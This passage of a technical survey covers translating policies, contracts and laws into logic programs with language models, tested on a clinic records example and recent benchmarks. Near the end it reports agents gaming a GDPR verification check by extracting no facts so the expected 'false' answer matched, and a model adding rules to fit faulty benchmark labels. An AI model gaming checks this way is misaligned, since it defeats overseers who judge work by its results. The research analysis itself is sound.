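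| Method | Valid, easy | Valid, hard | Right violation, easy | Right violation, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 22.9% | 10.3% | 0.545 | 0.541 |
| New method, no refinement | 40.4% | 31.7% | 0.528 | 0.583 |
| New method, three rounds | 65.1% | 55.2% | 0.576 | 0.586 |
| People | – | – | 0.851 | 0.834 |

Refinement made valid proofs much more common, but the model identified the right violation only slightly more often. A proof is valid if the model's premises lead to its conclusion, and the model can make a proof valid by adding premises.

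One of the statements is "I left from the prison without checking out". GPT-3.5 proposed a violation of the norm of authority, but its first explanation lacked a premise. The model then added that leaving a prison without permission is disobedience towards the guards, along with premises about the legal power to control inmates. From the statement alone, the speaker could be an inmate or a visitor who forgot to sign out.

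The logic in this study consists of Prolog-style implications without exceptions, so it cannot represent a harmful act that a doctor is permitted to perform or a conflict between two norms. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot handle dilemmas precisely. The lack of exceptions also makes careless premises more dangerous. For example, if the model added that hugging is a form of compression, the rules above would prove that hugging a dog violates the norm of care.

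### Added premises that decide the case

Contracts also depend heavily on unstated assumptions. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, re-examined 400 examples from ContractNLI, a dataset based on real non-disclosure agreements. Each example asks whether a statement follows from a clause, contradicts it or does neither. Under strict logic, 71 statements originally labelled as following from the clause needed a further assumption. For example, one clause limits the use of information to "the purpose for which it was disclosed". This doesn't strictly imply that use is limited to the purposes stated in the agreement, because the agreement might not state the purpose of the disclosure.

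The researchers then tested five models on an enlarged set of 610 examples. Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated a neutral statement as following from the clause in 20.3% of the examples when it answered directly, and in 3.9% when it translated the text into classical logic and the solver Z3 worked out the answer. The other four models also made this error less often with the solver, but they made the opposite error more often because their formulas lacked assumptions that a valid inference needed.

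Unwarranted assumptions can still enter when a model translates a contract into logic. The prompt told the models to write down the assumptions that a contract takes for granted, but they sometimes invented assumptions, which a solver treats exactly like sentences of the contract. For a clause that required each party to return all materials on request, the translation added axioms about permissions, further duties to return materials, and duties that survive the end of the agreement, none of which had any basis in the clause.

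Wang and colleagues also asked the models to work out the solver's verdict themselves from the formulas. All five models sometimes reported that a statement followed or was contradicted when Z3, given the same formulas, found it neutral. The models were evidently using assumptions that the formulas did not contain, so listing the assumptions is useful only if a solver runs on the list.

Nor is a convincing premise evidence that a conclusion follows. Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, gave the model DeepSeek v3.2 a premise and a claim and asked for two chains of reasoning. The "helpful" chain had to lead to the claim, and the "unhelpful" one to a neutral or opposite conclusion. Software then translated the sentences into propositional logic, which has no defaults, treating similar atoms as identical. The table shows how often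 the claim could be proved in 250 cases per dataset where it was supposed to follow:

| Premises added | Short stories | Arguments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 27.6% |
| The dataset's own premise | 52.0% | 29.2% |
| One generated step | 62.4% | 48.0% |
| Three generated steps | 71.6% | 56.0% |

The generated premises closed more gaps than the dataset's own, but the model had been given the claim when it generated them. It also produced the unhelpful chains on request. For example, a model asked why Tom's signature permits the release of Mia's record could answer that guardians decide for their children, but if asked why it doesn't, could answer that only patients can waive their own privacy.

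In the later *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs*, Feng and Hunter (2026) also told the model whether the premise supports or contradicts the claim. With up to four added steps, the share of relations that the software classified correctly rose from 42.6% to 55.5%. This is a reasonable way to reconstruct an argument whose conclusion is known, but it would be a poor way to decide a case, since the model writes its premises to fit a verdict it has been given. GPT-4o did something similar when it added a priority between two moral duties to complete a proof.

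### Finding the assumptions that matter

Wang and colleagues propose letting lawyers decide which assumptions are acceptable. The solver would first use only what the text establishes. It would then find the smallest set of additional axioms that would change the verdict from neutral to a definite answer, and a lawyer would accept or reject them. The lawyer would not need to list all the relevant background knowledge in advance. The researchers have not tested the idea.

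An ASP program can carry out a similar search. Suppose someone has suggested two background rules for the clinic, one that lets a guardian consent for a child and one that lets any relative do so:

```
{ assume(guardian; relative) }.

consent(X) :- child(X), guardian(G,X), agreed(G,X), assume(guardian).
consent(X) :- child(X), relative(G,X), agreed(G,X), assume(relative).

:- forbidden(mia).
#minimize { 1,A : assume(A) }.
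```

The first line lets the solver accept or reject each assumption. The constraint requires an answer in which the ban on releasing Mia's record does not apply, and the last line minimizes the number of assumptions. If the file lists Tom only as Mia's guardian, the solver returns `assume(guardian)`. If it also lists him as a relative, either assumption is enough, and the program ranks them equally even if only one is sensible. A lawyer should therefore see every smallest set of assumptions. The search considers only the listed assumptions, so it cannot find one that nobody has suggested.

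In a program with defaults, the search has to cover definite verdicts as well as neutral ones, because an added assumption can reverse a definite verdict. The assumption about guardians does this in Mia's case.

### Why added rules need exceptions and labels

People and language models both state background knowledge as if it had no exceptions. The implicit facts that GPT-4.1 listed for the overtaking rule included a prohibition on crossing a solid white line. But another of the 20 traffic rules permits drivers to cross such a line where it marks the edge of the carriageway, so encoding the prohibition as a strict rule would contradict the traffic rules.

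The same could happen at the clinic. Suppose a later clause of its policy requires patients over 14 to sign for themselves, so that the program derives `-consent(leo)` for a 15-year-old who has not signed. If Leo's father has agreed, the added rule about guardians derives `consent(leo)`. The program then has no answer set, and the clinic gets no answer about Leo or any other patient in the same run. A safer version of the rule is

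```
% ADDED: not in the policy's text
consent(X) :- child(X), guardian(G,X), agreed(G,X),
              assume(guardian),
              not ab(guardian,G,X), not -consent(X).

ab(guardian,G,X) :- authority_removed(G,X).
```

The condition `not -consent(X)` blocks the added rule whenever the policy rules out consent. The `ab` condition allows for exceptions discovered later, such as a court order that removes a father's authority over his child. Because `ab` takes both the guardian and the child as arguments, the mother can still consent. In DDL, the translator can give the added rule its own label and make every conflicting rule from the policy superior to it.

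The comment and the atom `assume(guardian)` show that the rule was added and is not part of the policy. The atom also lets the clinic turn the rule on and off, so it can run each case with and without the fact `assume(guardian)` and send the case to a person if the answers differ. Mia's case would go to a person, while the case of an adult who signed for herself would not.

Proofs can help the person who reviews the case. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (Tudor, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how s(CASP) justifies each answer by showing the steps that led to it, and can present them in ordinary language. In s(CASP), the `#abducible` declaration marks atoms that the program may assume without proof. In Mia's case, the justification for releasing her record would include `assume(guardian)`, so the reviewer would see that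 the release depends on a rule that is not in the policy. If the policy's owner agrees with the rule, the simplest remedy is to add a sentence about guardians to the policy.

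## Turning a case into facts

A finished program contains the clinic's rules and perhaps some background knowledge, but nothing about Ann. Before the solver can decide her case, a language model has to fill in the schema of possible facts from her file. For the policy on releasing records, it might return

```
{ "patient": "ann", "consent": false,
  "court_order": true, "suspended": true }
```

A short script converts this into `patient(ann)`, `court_order(ann)` and `suspended(ann)`, and writes nothing for consent. The solver adds the three facts to the rules and derives that release is forbidden. This conclusion comes from the solver, but it depends on the values the language model returned. In *Legal2LogicICL*, Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) turn contract disputes into facts for PROLEG, a logic programming language for law, and warn that errors at this step carry through to the reasoning.

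### A missed exception

Suppose Ann's file contains a court order and, forty pages later, a letter from the court suspending it. The model finds the order but misses the letter. Because the rule for the duty to release contains only `not suspended(X)`, the solver derives `obligatory(ann)`, and the clinic releases a record it was required to withhold. The output doesn't reveal the error, because the answer set is the same as for a patient with a valid order, and running the solver again gives the same result.

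What a missed fact does depends on its place in the rules. In each row of this table, the facts listed are the only ones in the file apart from `patient(ann)`:

| Facts in the file | Fact the model misses | Correct answer | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| consent | consent | may release | must not release |
| court order | court order | must release | must not release |
| court order, suspension | suspension | must not release | must release |

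The first two errors wrongly withhold the record, while the third wrongly discloses it. A test that counts wrong values in the schema would score all three the same.

Nair and colleagues see an advantage in ASP's defaults, which let the solver reach "the most likely outcomes" when a query is incomplete. The solver does so only if the default is likely to be true. If courts suspended half their orders, the clinic's program would still treat every order without a recorded suspension as valid.

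### The five steps of Policy-as-Logic

Nair and colleagues tested this division of labour on four kinds of policy. Their method, Policy-as-Logic, has five steps:

1. **Semantic parsing.** Claude Opus 4.7 reads the policy once and writes the ASP program, the schema and the mappings between text, atoms and decisions. The prompt tells it to encode every exception and edge case, and to leave out facts about particular cases.
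2. **Extraction.** For each query, a second model fills in the schema.
3. **Grounding.** The mappings turn the extracted values into atoms, and the program's variables give way to the individuals in the case.
4. **Solving.** The solver clingo computes the answer sets.
5. **Interpretation.** The mappings turn the resulting atoms into a decision, for example by converting cents into dollars.

Three of the policies come from RuleArena, a benchmark of real-world rules. They cover airline baggage fees (300 queries), US income tax (300) and NBA player transactions (216). In the NBA queries, the task is to find the team and the operation that break the salary rules. The fourth is a human resources (HR) policy, which the system must use to classify 300 workplace situations as safe or unsafe.

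Four models with downloadable weights took turns as the extractor. As a baseline, the same models answered directly from the policy text, with no solved example or, except for HR, with one. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. In the table, the first figure is the accuracy of Policy-as-Logic and the second is the better of the baseline results:

| Model | Airline | Tax | NBA | HR |
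|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 1.00 / 0.38 | 0.31 / 0.10 | 0.48 / 0.25 | 0.96 / 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.94 / 0.07 | 0.31 / 0.07 | 0.50 / 0.39 | 0.94 / 0.96 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.97 / 0.07 | 0.31 / 0.03 | 0.49 / 0.32 | 0.97 / 0.96 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 0.61 / 0.01 | 0.31 / 0.00 | 0.36 / 0.32 | 0.93 / 0.96 |

*DeonticBench* reports accuracies from 0.00 to 0.40 for policy-as-code on airline fees, where a model writes a new program for every case.

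A language model rewrote each query in six ways to test robustness: longer, paraphrased, with distracting details, with misleading context, in a cheerful tone and in a frustrated tone. Another model checked that the meaning had stayed the same. Policy-as-Logic lost little accuracy on the rewritten queries. With GPT-OSS, its accuracy on airline fees fell from 1.00 to 0.98, while the better baseline's fell from 0.38 to 0.27. On tax, every baseline fell to 0.00 and Policy-as-Logic stayed between 0.24 and 0.29. The rewrites test whether changes of style disrupt the extraction, but not specifically what happens when an exception is hard to find, as with the suspension letter in Ann's file.

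Nair and colleagues print one extraction error by Granite, the smallest model, from each domain:

- For a flight from Wuhan to Portland, Granite entered the route as "U.S." instead of "China", so the solver charged domestic baggage fees. The total came to $2,249 instead of $2,314.
- It copied gross receipts of $29,314 as $29,114, which changed the final tax figure by $1,956.
- It entered a basketball player's new salary of $30 million as the salary under the previous contract, which was $16 million. The program then missed a violation of the salary cap.
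- It treated a reminder that vaping before meetings breaks the rules as evidence of substance abuse.

In each case a reviewer could find the mistake by comparing the extracted values with the query. A model that reasons directly may not list these values for a reviewer to check.

The method also uses fewer tokens per query in three of the four domains, because the extractor reads only the schema. The researchers describe the saving as about tenfold, but only the airline queries reach that figure:

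| Domain | Direct answer, no example | Policy-as-Logic |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 11,684 | 1,175 |
| NBA | 21,846 | 2,879 |
| Tax | 9,816 | 4,143 |
| HR | 502 | 975 |

For the short HR policy, the schema and instructions are longer than the policy itself, so Policy-as-Logic costs almost twice as much. These figures exclude the one-time cost of writing the program.

### What the comparison can show

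The airline result shows that a weaker model can apply a complicated policy well if a stronger one has already translated it. It does not show that Policy-as-Logic is more accurate than a strong model reasoning directly, because Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the programs but was not one of the baseline models. The baseline responses were also short, averaging 63 tokens on airline fees and 28 on tax without a solved example, which leaves little room for writing out a calculation.

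The airline program also benefited from its instruction to prefer the cheapest assignment. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, found that RuleArena's reference answers apply the complimentary baggage allowance to the bags on which it saves the most money, a convention missing from the supplied policy. In one first-class case, the total is $949 if items 2 and 5 are complimentary and $1,019 if items 2 and 3 are, and the reference answer is $949. The benchmark's own prompts, which Nair and colleagues used for the baseline, do not state this convention either. This advantage cannot explain most of the gap, however, because only 94 of the 300 queries had more than one answer set.

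A fault in the program probably caused most of the tax errors. All four extractors scored 0.58 on the easiest level, 0.28 on the next and 0.07 on the hardest. If extraction had caused most of the errors, the larger models should have done better than Granite, as they did on airline fees. The identical scores suggest that the program, or the schema and mappings that came with it, could not handle the failed cases however well a model read them. This is an inference, since Nair and colleagues do not break down the tax errors, but they acknowledge that the programs for some domains had known gaps.

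Errors in the reference answers explain only a small part of the low score. Xiao and Cai found that RuleArena's tax calculator does not apply the form's instruction to enter zero when a subtotal is negative. Correcting this changes 27 of the 300 answers, but Policy-as-Logic got 207 wrong. A reliable solver is of little use when the program lacks some of the rules, and three newer models that reasoned at length before answering directly did better on the same cases. They got between 195 and 241 right by the original reference answers, compared with 93 for Policy-as-Logic, and between 220 and 261 by the corrected ones.

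### Measurable conditions and judgments

Nair and colleagues explain the HR result by distinguishing matters of knowledge from matters of belief. The extractor can copy a bag's weight from the query, but it has to judge whether a message is intended to cause harm. Their HR rules are also simple. For example, one bans working under the influence of drugs or alcohol, and once the extractor has decided whether a message shows substance abuse at work, the solver has almost nothing left to infer.

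Ethical rules rely heavily on judgments because they seldom list the acts they cover. Laws also use broad terms. According to *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025), legislators choose words such as "reasonable" and "fair" to let courts decide case by case, and such words cannot be broken down into well-defined factors. Suppose the clinic adopts a rule against any release that would harm the patient. The translator can write `forbidden(X) :- harmful(X).` in a few seconds, but the difficulty is in deciding whether the schema entry `harmful` applies to a given release.

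A true-or-false entry also hides disagreement. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses a US judge, Kevin Newsom, who used ChatGPT to test the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". This use assumes that the question has one correct answer and that the model can supply it. For contested terms, the assumption that there is one correct answer may be the weaker of the two, although critics usually attack the other.

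Dutch insolvency law shows how the two kinds of condition can work together. Under Article 42 of the Dutch Bankruptcy Act, an insolvency practitioner can undo a voluntary transaction that harmed creditors if the debtor knew or should have known that it would. Boven, Behnke and Graus (2026), in *Machina Pauliana*, wrote the rules by hand in Catala, a programming language for law. Language models extracted the dates and simple facts, and also judged the contested conditions, with or without similar past judgments to consult. The table gives F1 scores across three models on ten cases:

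| Condition | F1 |
|---|---|
| The transaction was voluntary | 0.82–0.89 |
| It harmed the creditors | 0.75–0.86 |
| The parties knew or should have known | 0.10–0.25 |

The final verdict was correct in six or seven of the ten cases, and supplying past judgments did not clearly help. Most of the cases came from a journal that selects legally interesting decisions, so routine cases may be easier. In one case, a single finding determined the result. All three models found the debtor's knowledge unproven, so the program concluded that the transaction had to stand. The court had treated the knowledge as established because nobody had sufficiently disputed it, which was hard to tell from the facts the models received.

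The same case shows why measurable conditions belong in the program. The law presumes knowledge for certain transactions made within a year before the bankruptcy. One model's explanation applied this presumption to a transaction from 2005, although the bankruptcy was in 2009. The program compared the two dates and correctly did not apply the presumption.

Formal structure can still help when every condition is a judgment. *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (von Cossel, 2026) studied Germany's law against incitement to hatred. An expert drew the offence as a tree of conditions, and language models answered yes or no to each, using legal material selected for it. For instance, a post that calls for violence against a protected group may still be legal if it is not suited to disturbing the public peace. Of the posts this method marked as illegal, 80–86% were illegal, compared with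 34–49% when the models answered without the tree. The method found 82–89% of the illegal posts.

The HR policy and the German offence differ in how many conditions must be combined. A post is illegal under the German offence only if three conditions all hold, and a model that answers in one step can confuse offensive posts with illegal ones. The tree makes the model consider each condition. The selected legal material may also account for some of the improvement. For an ethical rule, this suggests dividing a broad judgment into narrower ones where the rule's text allows it, but a solver cannot correct the narrower judgments either.

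### Asking for simpler facts

A schema can require more judgment than necessary. In one example from Xue and colleagues, a hospital receives medical supplies for treating patients and passes them to other clinics without consent. The expected facts include `violation_of_agreement`, which is a legal conclusion. If the schema instead recorded what the hospital did with the supplies and whether the owner agreed, a rule could derive the violation, and a lawyer could check that rule once for all cases.

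Alviano, Grillo and colleagues tested this approach on puzzles and planning problems in *Integrating Answer Set Programming and Large Language Models for Enhanced Structured Representation*. In one puzzle, a Llama model with eight billion parameters had trouble assigning a wall to the correct square. When the researchers asked it only for the two squares on either side of the wall and used ASP rules to derive the rest, the F1 score for that puzzle rose from 49–63% to 91–98%, depending on the prompt. The clinic could similarly ask the model only for the date on a consent form and use the program to determine whether the consent has expired.

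LLMASP sends a separate prompt for each kind of atom. A file describes every atom in ordinary language, and the model must reply "NONE" if the text does not contain the answer. In one example, a customer asks for three apples and some milk. The model extracts no quantity for the milk, and an ASP rule then supplies a default of one. On texts from 16 problem domains, separate prompts raised the F1 score from 73.7% to 80.9% for the small Llama model and from 90.4% to 98.1% for one with 70 billion parameters. Describing the format of the atoms mattered more, since without it the two models scored only 20.1% and 12.8%, respectively. These texts came from templates that state each fact outright, so a real case file would be harder.

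A later version of LLMASP uses output grammars, which restrict what the model can write. Grillo, in *LLMASP*, compared a grammar for JSON, a labelled data format, with one for CSV, a plain table. When the prompt included a description of the problem, average accuracy over the 16 problems was about 79% with JSON and 75% with CSV. JSON took 665 seconds, compared with 540 for CSV.

A grammar guarantees the form of the output but not its truth. On a scheduling problem, the better JSON version was still only 45% accurate. A grammar can also cause an error if it leaves out the right answer. One of Grillo's examples permits only the names Alice, Marco and Luca, so the model would have to output a wrong name for a sentence about anyone else. If the clinic's grammar allows only "true" or "false" for a suspension, the model has no way to report that the file doesn't settle the matter.

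### When the file does not settle a fact

Adding a third value solves part of this problem. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (2025) describes a method in which a model assesses separately whether a statement can be verified and whether it can be refuted. The result is true, false or undefined. Applied to the clinic, a verified suspension would become `suspended(ann)`, a refuted one would become `-suspended(ann)`, and an undefined one would produce no atom. The program can then report the gap:

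```
ask(suspended,X) :- court_order(X),
                    not suspended(X), not -suspended(X).
```

If the model misses the letter in Ann's file, the answer set still contains the duty to release her record, but it also contains `ask(suspended,ann)`, so a clerk can check with the court before sending anything. The `ask` atom appears only if the model marks the suspension as undefined, rather than treating the lack of evidence for it as proof that the order stands.

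Models often mishandle facts that a case doesn't state. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tested six models on 320 scenarios, each with three instructions for missing facts: treat them all as unknown, treat them all as false, or treat them as false only for certain predicates. In one scenario, software has passed its tests, but nothing shows that anyone approved its release. The models had most trouble with the third instruction. When it required them to treat a missing fact as false, Mistral Medium 3.5 did so in 57% of cases, Llama 4 Scout in 5%, and Llama 4 Maverick in almost 100%. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) tests the same distinction on both real and artificial documents.

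The mistakes also affected when the models asked for more information. In a version where they had to approve a request, deny it or ask for more information, four of the six asked in 21–39% of the cases that they should have denied. Llama 4 Scout did so in 46%, and Maverick never did. A clinic can avoid this problem by having the model report only what the file contains. The program can then specify, for each predicate, whether information missing from the file counts as false.

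The missing fact may not affect the answer. *QuestBench* (2025), a test of whether models can ask the right question, calls a problem underspecified if the available information does not determine the answer. A solver can test for this by running the case once with `suspended(ann)` and once with `-suspended(ann)`. If Ann has consented, the clinic may release her record in both runs, so a clerk who only needs permission doesn't have to call the court. If she has not consented, the clinic must release the record in one run and must not release it in the other.

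Chatbots controlled by ASP programs already ask users for missing facts. *Reliable Conversational Agents under ASP Control that Understand Natural Language* (Zeng, 2025) describes AutoConcierge, a restaurant adviser built with the STAR framework. GPT-4 turns each message into atoms, and an ASP program checks whether the user has given a type of food, a price range and a customer rating. If one is missing, the program makes the chatbot ask for it. A user who has no preference about ratings gets an entry that accepts low, average and high, which distinguishes "any rating" from a question not yet answered.

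The user's reply also has to go through extraction, which can introduce new errors. In an earlier test on 500 restaurant descriptions, GPT-3.5 converted the text into predicates with 89.33% accuracy. In Zeng's sample conversation, a user will eat anything except curry, and GPT-4 records this as a refusal of all Indian and Thai food, which may be a sensible guess but is not what the user said. At the clinic, a clerk who answers a question about a court order should therefore see the resulting atom in plain words before the solver uses it.

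## Checking and repairing a translation

A wrong rule affects every patient it covers, while a wrong fact in one patient's file affects only that patient. The easiest way to look for wrong rules is to run the program and show its output to the model that wrote the program.

### Revising after reading the solver's output

In Ishay and Lee's system, the model writes a program and clingo runs it. The model then receives the problem, its program and clingo's output, and replies with either UPDATE, which replaces the whole program, or PASS, which accepts it. The prompt tells the model to reply PASS only if it is certain. The loop ends with a PASS or after ten revisions. The model does not receive the right answer, so it has to compare the output with the problem's text.

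With the short guide to ASP in the prompt, revision raised average accuracy over all the benchmarks from 54.6% to 78.0%. The last column of the table gives the share of accepted programs whose answer was wrong:

| Model | First program | After revision | Wrong acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.7% | 93.9% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.1% | 86.9% | 8.8% |
| o4-mini | 36.6% | 82.3% | 12.4% |
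| DeepSeek R1 | 56.3% | 81.9% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 31.5% | 45.0% | 37.3% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged fewer than 0.5 revisions per problem, while DeepSeek V3 averaged more than five and still accepted many wrong programs. A model that writes poor ASP also seems to be bad at recognizing errors in it.

The average gain hides which mistakes the loop removes. For the logic-grid puzzles and Sudoku variants, the counts of faulty first drafts given earlier changed as follows:

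| Outcome of the faulty program | First program | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax error | 360 | 18 |
| Time limit exceeded | 17 | 9 |
| No answer set | 116 | 104 |
| Wrong answer set | 117 | 127 |

The total fell by 352, and syntax errors account for 342 of that. Programs that ran but gave a wrong answer became slightly more common, probably because some programs had a second fault that the syntax error had hidden. Programs without an answer set are hard to repair because clingo reports only that no answer set exists. Ishay and Lee suggest also giving the model a small set of rules that conflict with one another.

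Revision sometimes made the results worse. On the credulous questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 97.5% to 93.8% and DeepSeek V3 from 71.0% to 55.3%. Without the guide, the average for all five models fell by about three points. This is possibly because these problems can have several correct answer sets, and a model may revise a correct program to produce only one. Such a revision would be harmful when a policy is ambiguous, because the program would no longer show that the policy allows two outcomes.

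### What a solver cannot detect

Clingo receives the program and the facts, but not the policy. It can reject a badly formed line, report that a program has no answer set, and list conditions that no fact or rule can establish. Otherwise, it computes the consequences of the rules it is given. If the clinic's ban contains `-consent(X)` instead of `not consent(X)`, the ban does not protect a patient with an empty file, which is the correct output for the rule as written. The output can also contain both a ban and a permission for the same act, unless the translator has added a rule that reports the conflict.

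In *An Empirical Study of Conformal Prediction in LLM with ASP Scaffolds*, Kaur, McPheat and colleagues (2025) show that a syntax check can guarantee little. Their method draws several ASP programs from a small Llama model until the set contains an acceptable one with a chosen probability. A program is acceptable if clingo can parse it, so the statistical guarantee only covers syntax, not meaning. On questions about the relative position of objects, the method raised accuracy from 45% to 80% when the answer took one step of reasoning, though the baseline had only one attempt per question. When the answer took 15 steps, the method's accuracy was 0.5%.

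The number of answer sets can still be a useful warning. Kaur and colleagues found programs in which the model had put two facts on one line, separated by a comma. Clingo reads a comma between conclusions as "or". Suppose the clinic must both warn a patient and send a copy before it destroys a record, and the translator writes

```
obligatory(warn,X), obligatory(copy,X) :- old_record(X).
```

The program then has two answer sets, each containing one of the duties, so neither duty is a skeptical conclusion. Writing two rules fixes this.

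Most of the errors described so far produce no such warning, and each needs a check that uses the policy as well as the program:

| Error | Clingo's response | A check that can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| `-not(consent(X))` | error message | running the program |
| `-consent(X)` in the ban instead of `not consent(X)` | none | a test case with an empty file |
| `not lawsuit(X)` where the policy requires proof | none | a test case in which nobody has searched |
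| No general ban | none | a list of clauses that have no rule |
| "And" instead of "or" between exceptions | none | two cases that differ in one exception |
| Two names for consent | sometimes a message | a list of conditions that have no source |
| Two kinds of consent merged | none | a test case with consent to treatment only |
| Reversed priority | none | a test case in which both norms apply |
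| Invented rule | none | a list of rules that have no clause |
| Suspension letter missed in a file | none | a comparison of the atoms with the file |

### Programs written with the answers available

A model can find its own semantic errors if it has examples with known answers. Higuera Ruiz, Hofmarcher and Leoveanu-Condrei (2026), in *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models*, gave nine models an empty file, a solver and one hour to write a complete ASP program for answering questions about images or short videos. The models received each scene as a list of facts rather than as a picture, and each question as a series of operations, such as "select the frisbee, then check that it is yellow". They had to write the rules that carry out these operations.

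Each model could read 100 training examples, edit its program and run it on any of them. The researchers then scored the program on 200 other examples and repeated the process three times. CLEVR contains artificial scenes, GQA real photographs, and CLEVRER videos of colliding objects:

| Model | CLEVR | GQA | CLEVRER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.8% | 95.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 97.5% | 95.3% |
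| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100% | 92.8% | 92.7% |
| GPT-5 | 98.7% | 41.8% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100% | 85.0% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.2% | 85.0% | 39.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 17.7% | 0% | 0.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An existing human-written program for GQA scored 77.5%. The two gpt-oss models scored zero because one stopped after a command or two and the other mostly wrote its commands in a form the system could not read, so their scores are not evidence about the quality of their ASP.

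Access to the solver usually helped a great deal. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to write the GQA program in a single response, none of its three attempts ran. GPT-5 was the exception, scoring 50.2% in a single response but only 41.8% with the solver. Most of its failures on GQA were on kinds of questions it had written no rules for, so the program gave no answer.

These tasks supply feedback that a policy usually lacks. After each trial run, the model received its program's answer, the expected answer and whether the two matched. This made it easy to detect a program that ran but gave a wrong answer, whereas in Ishay and Lee's loop the model had to detect the mistake itself. A new policy has no answered cases, and the clinic's past decisions may contain mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added a block of rules to its GQA program to handle inconsistent labels in the data, including one that classifies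 water as a "place". Such rules improve a benchmark score, but in a policy program they would encode a clerk's past errors.

### Review by other models and by lawyers

Without answered cases, other models can review the translation. Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, tried this on the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's data protection law. A drafting agent takes an article of the law and writes a scenario of 200–300 words ending in a yes-or-no question, a rule with conditions and exceptions, and the facts of the scenario. A separate program applies the rule to the facts. Four other agents then give scores from 0 to 100:

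- The scenario verifier checks that the story is realistic, relevant and detailed enough to decide.
- The representation verifier checks the form of the rule.
- The logical verifier checks that the answer follows from the rule and the facts.
- The legal verifier checks the rule and facts against the article.

The verifiers' comments go back to the drafting agent, which tries again until the average score exceeds 70. The average is a weak safeguard, because a sample that scored 95 from each of the first three verifiers and 0 from the legal verifier would average 71.25 and pass.

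The agents produced 400 samples above the threshold. Six people with experience in AI and legal reasoning selected 120 whose facts and law seemed clear, then sorted them into good and bad by checking whether the scenario fitted the article, the rule and facts were reasonable, and the reasoning was sound. A legal expert reviewed their decisions. Each person had different samples, so the study has no measure of agreement between reviewers. It also gives examples of the failures but doesn't count them.

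The good cases had explicit conditions. One concerned the right to data portability, which lets customers take their data to a competitor, and the rule listed the legal conditions correctly. The bad cases often had a valid rule and a coherent argument but misstated the law:

- **An exception that reached too far.** A company hires a health provider to examine its workers. The law lets health professionals process medical data for occupational medicine, but the rule asked only whether the health programme as a whole was covered. It therefore also permitted the company's personnel department to use workers' anxiety scores.
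- **A procedure treated as part of a right.** One rule made an identity check a condition of the right to data portability. Under this rule a customer has no right until the company completes the check, whereas in law the customer already has the right and the check only affects when the company may hand over the data.
- **The wrong negation.** To conclude that no exception applied, one rule required eight separate negative facts, such as `no_vital_interests_basis`. The answer was right only because the agent had entered all eight. Default negation would have assumed them and left the other side to prove an exception.
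- **Facts from the wrong situation.** A company planned to tick the advertising box in advance, and the question was whether the change was legal. The extracted facts described the old design.

The first error is simple to express in ASP. The agents' rule resembled `lawful(Data) :- medical_use(Data).`, which gives one verdict for everyone who handles the data. Writing `lawful(Org,Data) :- medical_use(Org,Data).` gives each organization its own verdict. A solver would not detect the missing argument, and a test case would expose it only if the tester thought of the personnel department.

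Nguyen and colleagues also found agents gaming the check. When the expected answer was "false", the fact-extraction agent sometimes extracted no facts, so the rule failed and the answer matched. A clinic that scores translations only by their final answers would count this as a success.

### Test cases written from the policy

Programmers test software with examples whose results they know, and policies can be tested the same way. In *LLM-ARC*, Kalyanpur, Saravanakumar and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo write an ASP program together with such tests. The model received clingo's explanation of each failed test and corrected the program or the test. On the FOLIO reasoning problems, writing tests improved performance by 6.6%, and the correction loop added another 5%. A version trained on records of its own corrections reached 88.32% accuracy.

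Their tests come in four kinds, which suit programs with several answer sets. At the clinic they might be:

| The test requires | Facts | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| a conclusion in every answer set | patient | `forbidden(ann)` |
| a conclusion in at least one answer set | patient, under the careless drafter's rules | `release(ann)` |
| a conclusion in no answer set | patient, court order, suspension | no `obligatory(ann)` |
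| a contradiction | patient, record released, with the constraint against forbidden releases | no answer set |

As Kalyanpur and colleagues acknowledge, a program can pass every test and still be wrong. The model may have misread the policy and written the same mistake into both the program and the tests. A program can also pass for the wrong reason. If the translator omitted the rule about court orders, the third test would still pass, because a program without that rule never derives a duty to release. It is therefore safer for someone who has not seen the program to write the tests from the policy and to include cases where the file lacks a relevant fact.

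A solver can also generate cases for a person to judge. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless et al.) describes ARc, an Amazon service that checks chatbots' answers against a company's policy. For each case it generates, ARc's solver works out what the translated policy implies, and a person then decides whether that result is what the policy's writers intended. A lawyer can do this without learning any notation. The number of cases doubles with each yes-or-no fact, so three facts, such as consent, a court order and a suspension, give eight cases to review, but 20 facts give more than a million.

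### Pairs of cases that differ in one fact

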